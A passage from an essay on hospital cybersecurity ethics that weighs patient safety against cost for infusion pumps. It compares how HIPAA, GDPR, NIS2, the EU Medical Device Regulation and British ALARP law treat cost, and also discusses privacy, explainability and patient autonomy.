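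However, the pump comparison depends heavily on the chance of an attack over ten years, which nobody knows. If it is 20% instead of 6%, new pumps without a firewall cost only $10,000 per healthy year and easily beat the sepsis programme. If it is 1%, they cost $1.15 million per healthy year. The pumps and the sepsis programme are equally good at 15%. HSE expects employers to test their calculations this way, particularly to show that a measure isn't worth taking, so a hospital that reports only the $150,000 figure hasn't fully made its case.

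Economists also tend to give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. HSE's guidance sets a discount rate of 3.5% a year for costs but effectively 1.5% for health, because people value health more as they get richer. A healthy year gained ten years from now counts as 0.71 of a present one at 3.5% and 0.86 at 1.5%. Applying the higher rate to health would therefore lower the estimated value of protection against an attack ten years away by about a fifth.

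### Replies to the objection

Supporters of strong priority can reply that the money need not come from other patients' care. If the hospital would otherwise have paid the $0.9 million to shareholders or spent it on a new reception area, its patients lose no healthy years when it buys the pumps. A hospital that refuses a security measure because of its effect on care should therefore have to name the care it would cut. This reply is strong for a rich hospital but almost useless for poor ones like the rural hospitals in the previous section. They have little profit to draw on, and cutting administration may mean dismissing the only person who understands the network.

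The next reply is that exposing someone to harm is worse than failing to help, a distinction similar to the one medical ethics makes between non-maleficence and beneficence. The hospital endangers a patient by connecting them to a pump that it knows an attacker could control. If it doesn't start a sepsis programme, it fails to rescue people from an illness that it didn't cause.

This distinction has some merit, but it is hard to apply inside a hospital. An attacker would change the dose, not the hospital, and the patient with sepsis is also in the hospital's care and may have caught the infection there. To prefer the pumps to the sepsis programme, the hospital would also have to treat a healthy year lost to an attack as at least five times as important as one lost to sepsis (30 / 6 = 5). A factor of five is hard to defend to the family of someone who died of sepsis, though some extra weight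 seems reasonable when the hospital knows about the flaw and can fix it.

Supporters can also argue that totals ignore who gains and who loses. Counting healthy years favours people who have many left, so it gives less weight to saving an 85-year-old or someone with a lasting disability. The US Congress has barred Medicare from using a threshold based on such measures to decide what it covers. An attack on pumps would mainly harm very ill patients, who may have few healthy years left, and a hospital that looked only at the total might leave them unprotected.

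Spending more on security isn't always fairer, though. Sepsis is also common among old and very ill people, and a hospital that spends heavily on preventing rare attacks may neglect patients with common conditions. Asking who benefits from each option is better than assuming that the security budget protects the weakest patients.

These replies support giving patient safety strong priority over economic value when the money would otherwise go to profit or avoidable administration. When the money would otherwise pay for care, either choice affects patients, so it is better to weigh all the costs and benefits fully, with some allowance for fairness and for dangers that the hospital itself creates.

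### How the law treats cost

Legislators have given different answers to the same question. The table compares five sets of rules.

| Law | Who must comply | Role of cost | Which risks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | One of four factors they must consider | Risks to electronic health information |
| GDPR, Article 32 (EU) | Organisations that handle personal data | One of several factors | Risks to people's rights and freedoms |
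| NIS2 directive, Article 21 (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including health care | One of several factors | Risks to networks and services, including the effects on society |
| Medical Device Regulation, Annex I (EU) | Manufacturers | The general requirements don't mention it | Risks to patients, users and others |
| Health and Safety at Work Act (Britain) | Employers | An excuse only if grossly disproportionate | Risks to workers and others whom the work affects |

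The HIPAA rule starts strictly. According to eCFR's *Security standards*, the US government's online text as of August 2026, organisations must "ensure" the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all their electronic health information. But in choosing how to do this, they must take account of their size and capabilities, their technical systems, the cost, and the probability and seriousness of the risks. The word "must" means that considering cost is a duty, not just a permission. (The postponed HIPAA proposal would leave organisations less discretion.)

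The risks on that list are risks to information. If an attacker changes a dose in a pump's records, the rule covers the damaged record, but the list doesn't require the hospital to consider how the dose affects the patient. A careful hospital would include that effect when judging how serious the risk is, but a less careful one could count only the cost of correcting the record. The reference to size also lets a small hospital justify doing less, although its patients are no less vulnerable.

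Under the GDPR, organisations weigh the cost of a measure against risks to people, so a hospital can't defend weak security by pointing out that its own losses would be small. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, goes further by requiring organisations to consider how severe an incident would be, including its social and economic impact, when they decide which measures are proportionate. That impact would naturally include longer queues at a neighbouring hospital. These two laws come closest to counting every cost and benefit, although neither requires anyone to add them up, and "appropriate" security can be interpreted in many ways.

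*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, has the strictest wording. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", which the regulation defines as the most they can be reduced without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. A login that protects a pump from attackers could fail this test if it delays an emergency dose, but not merely because it costs the manufacturer money. According to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for devices, similar wording in the older EU rules left no room for economic considerations.

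Patient safety doesn't have quite absolute priority over economic value. The remaining risks need only be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and manufacturers can consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which partly depends on what the industry can afford. But a manufacturer can't justify a risk simply by saying that a fix was too expensive. It must also reduce, as far as possible, the risks from bad interactions between its software and the surrounding IT. A pump that stops infusing when security AI blocks one network address would be hard to defend under that requirement.

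The regulation does much less to protect a patient on an old pump, because it binds pump manufacturers and not the hospitals that decide whether to keep a pump in use. The strictest duty therefore applies when a new device is designed, and the more flexible duties apply as the device ages on a ward.

British law deals with old equipment more directly. Its test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which the Court of Appeal described weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avoid it. The employer is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". HSE's staff guide gives two clear cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

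The guide accepts that upgrading older equipment to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, but the employer may still have to make a partial upgrade or find another protection. For the pumps, that suggests using the firewall. HSE also starts from established good practice, and doesn't let an employer use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine it. If good practice is to keep unpatchable devices in a separate part of the network, a hospital can't use such an analysis to justify not doing so.

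HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous industries, includes a rule that also suits security AI. If a measure moves risk onto other people, the employer should subtract that added risk from the measure's benefits. A detector that protects a hospital's records by disconnecting patients' pumps would get much less credit under this rule, because the hospital would have to subtract the risk to those patients.

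In principle, the British duty covers anyone an employer's work puts at risk, including patients. In England, however, a separate regulator, the Care Quality Commission, usually handles patient safety, so hospitals rarely face HSE inspectors over a patient's treatment. The disproportion factors also come from nuclear power, and nobody has established what they should be for an infusion pump.

### The EU's pending changes

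The European Commission's 2025 proposal would simplify the device rules but keep their central safety test. Its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) do not change the definition of "as far as possible". They would add "cybersecurity" to the existing duty to state which hardware, network features and security measures a device's software needs. This would make it easier for a hospital to check whether its network is good enough before buying a pump, but the hospital would still have to pay for the network.

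Manufacturers would also have to tell national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency about flaws that attackers are already exploiting, even if nobody has been seriously harmed. This could matter more to patients than the new wording, because a hospital's estimate of the chance of an attack should rise sharply once attackers start exploiting the pumps it uses.

Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. National governments also have to agree. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that in June they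 had not reached a common position and were still discussing how much of the EU's general cybersecurity law to include. Several were wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications. The current text therefore still applies, and the final one may differ from the proposal.

### Do privacy and understandability have the same claim?

The argument for giving safety extra weight also applies fairly well to privacy. Patients can't see who reads the log of their pump's network traffic, the hospital has a duty to keep their information confidential, and a supplier that profits from the log won't suffer if it leaks.

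But losses of privacy vary much more in severity than deaths do. An outsider who learns that a pump was busy at 3 a.m. has done almost no harm, so the hospital can count that loss in full and accept it if the log helps to stop an attack. An outsider who finds the address of a woman hiding from a violent ex-partner may get her killed, so it makes sense to treat that loss as a matter of safety and give it the same weight.

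Privacy also differs from safety in that patients can reasonably want different amounts of it. Hardly anyone wants a less safe pump for its own sake, but many people would share their readings with a researcher, and a strict rule that privacy comes first could stop them.

The case for putting understandability first is weaker because people mostly want it as a means to something else, such as catching errors. In the experiments described earlier, explanations improved clinicians' decisions only slightly and made some people's worse. A hospital that paid for explanations instead of a firewall would make its patients less safe. However, people deserve to know the reason for a decision they may want to challenge, such as which ward's alarms go first, even if knowing it saves nobody.

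EU law may soon require less explainability too. The Commission's proposal would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, so the Act's duty to make high-risk systems interpretable might not directly cover a detector inside a pump. According to the Council's report, several governments support a single set of rules for such devices, while some want to change the proposed powers for adding AI requirements to the device rules. A hospital that wants an explanation may have to require one in the contract.

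### Should autonomy come first?

Some people would put patients' autonomy above all of these. Loi and colleagues, who connected the aims of health IT to the four principles of medical ethics, point out that the principles are not ranked, so doctors and managers have to use their own judgement when the principles conflict. But perhaps the biggest change in medical ethics since the mid-twentieth century has been the move from doctors deciding what was good for patients to patients deciding for themselves. Loi and colleagues suggest that autonomy might also take priority in conflicts over cybersecurity.

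They mean respect for people's choices, not the more demanding aim of making people truly independent. A hospital can respect a choice by asking a question and acting on the answer.

Emdad, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified Utilitarian Ethics Framework for Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, prefer to judge health AI by how much good it does overall. On that view, a patient's choice matters because of its effects. Their evidence is weak. They sorted comments that 36 AI experts had made in a 2020 survey by theme and counted how often each theme came up. Lack of regulation came up 12 times and privacy once. These counts give some idea of what those experts worried about, but they don't show whether total benefit should override a patient's refusal.

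Loi and colleagues are unsure about their own suggestion. They say more research is needed to establish whether specialists put autonomy first, and whether they should. Even if specialists do, the public may not agree, and a popular view may still be wrong.

They also worry about whose autonomy a system serves, since detailed privacy settings give more control only to people who can understand them. Autonomy also involves more than privacy. A patient with an implant may care more about being able to live far from a clinic. Loi and colleagues think researchers should pay more attention to this side of autonomy, which depends on whether people can use the technology.

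Networks create another difficulty, because autonomy usually covers risks that people take for themselves. A patient can decide how accessible an implant should be to strangers, but a patient on a ward can't decide this for an infusion pump, since an attacker who gets into that pump may reach the one at the next bed.
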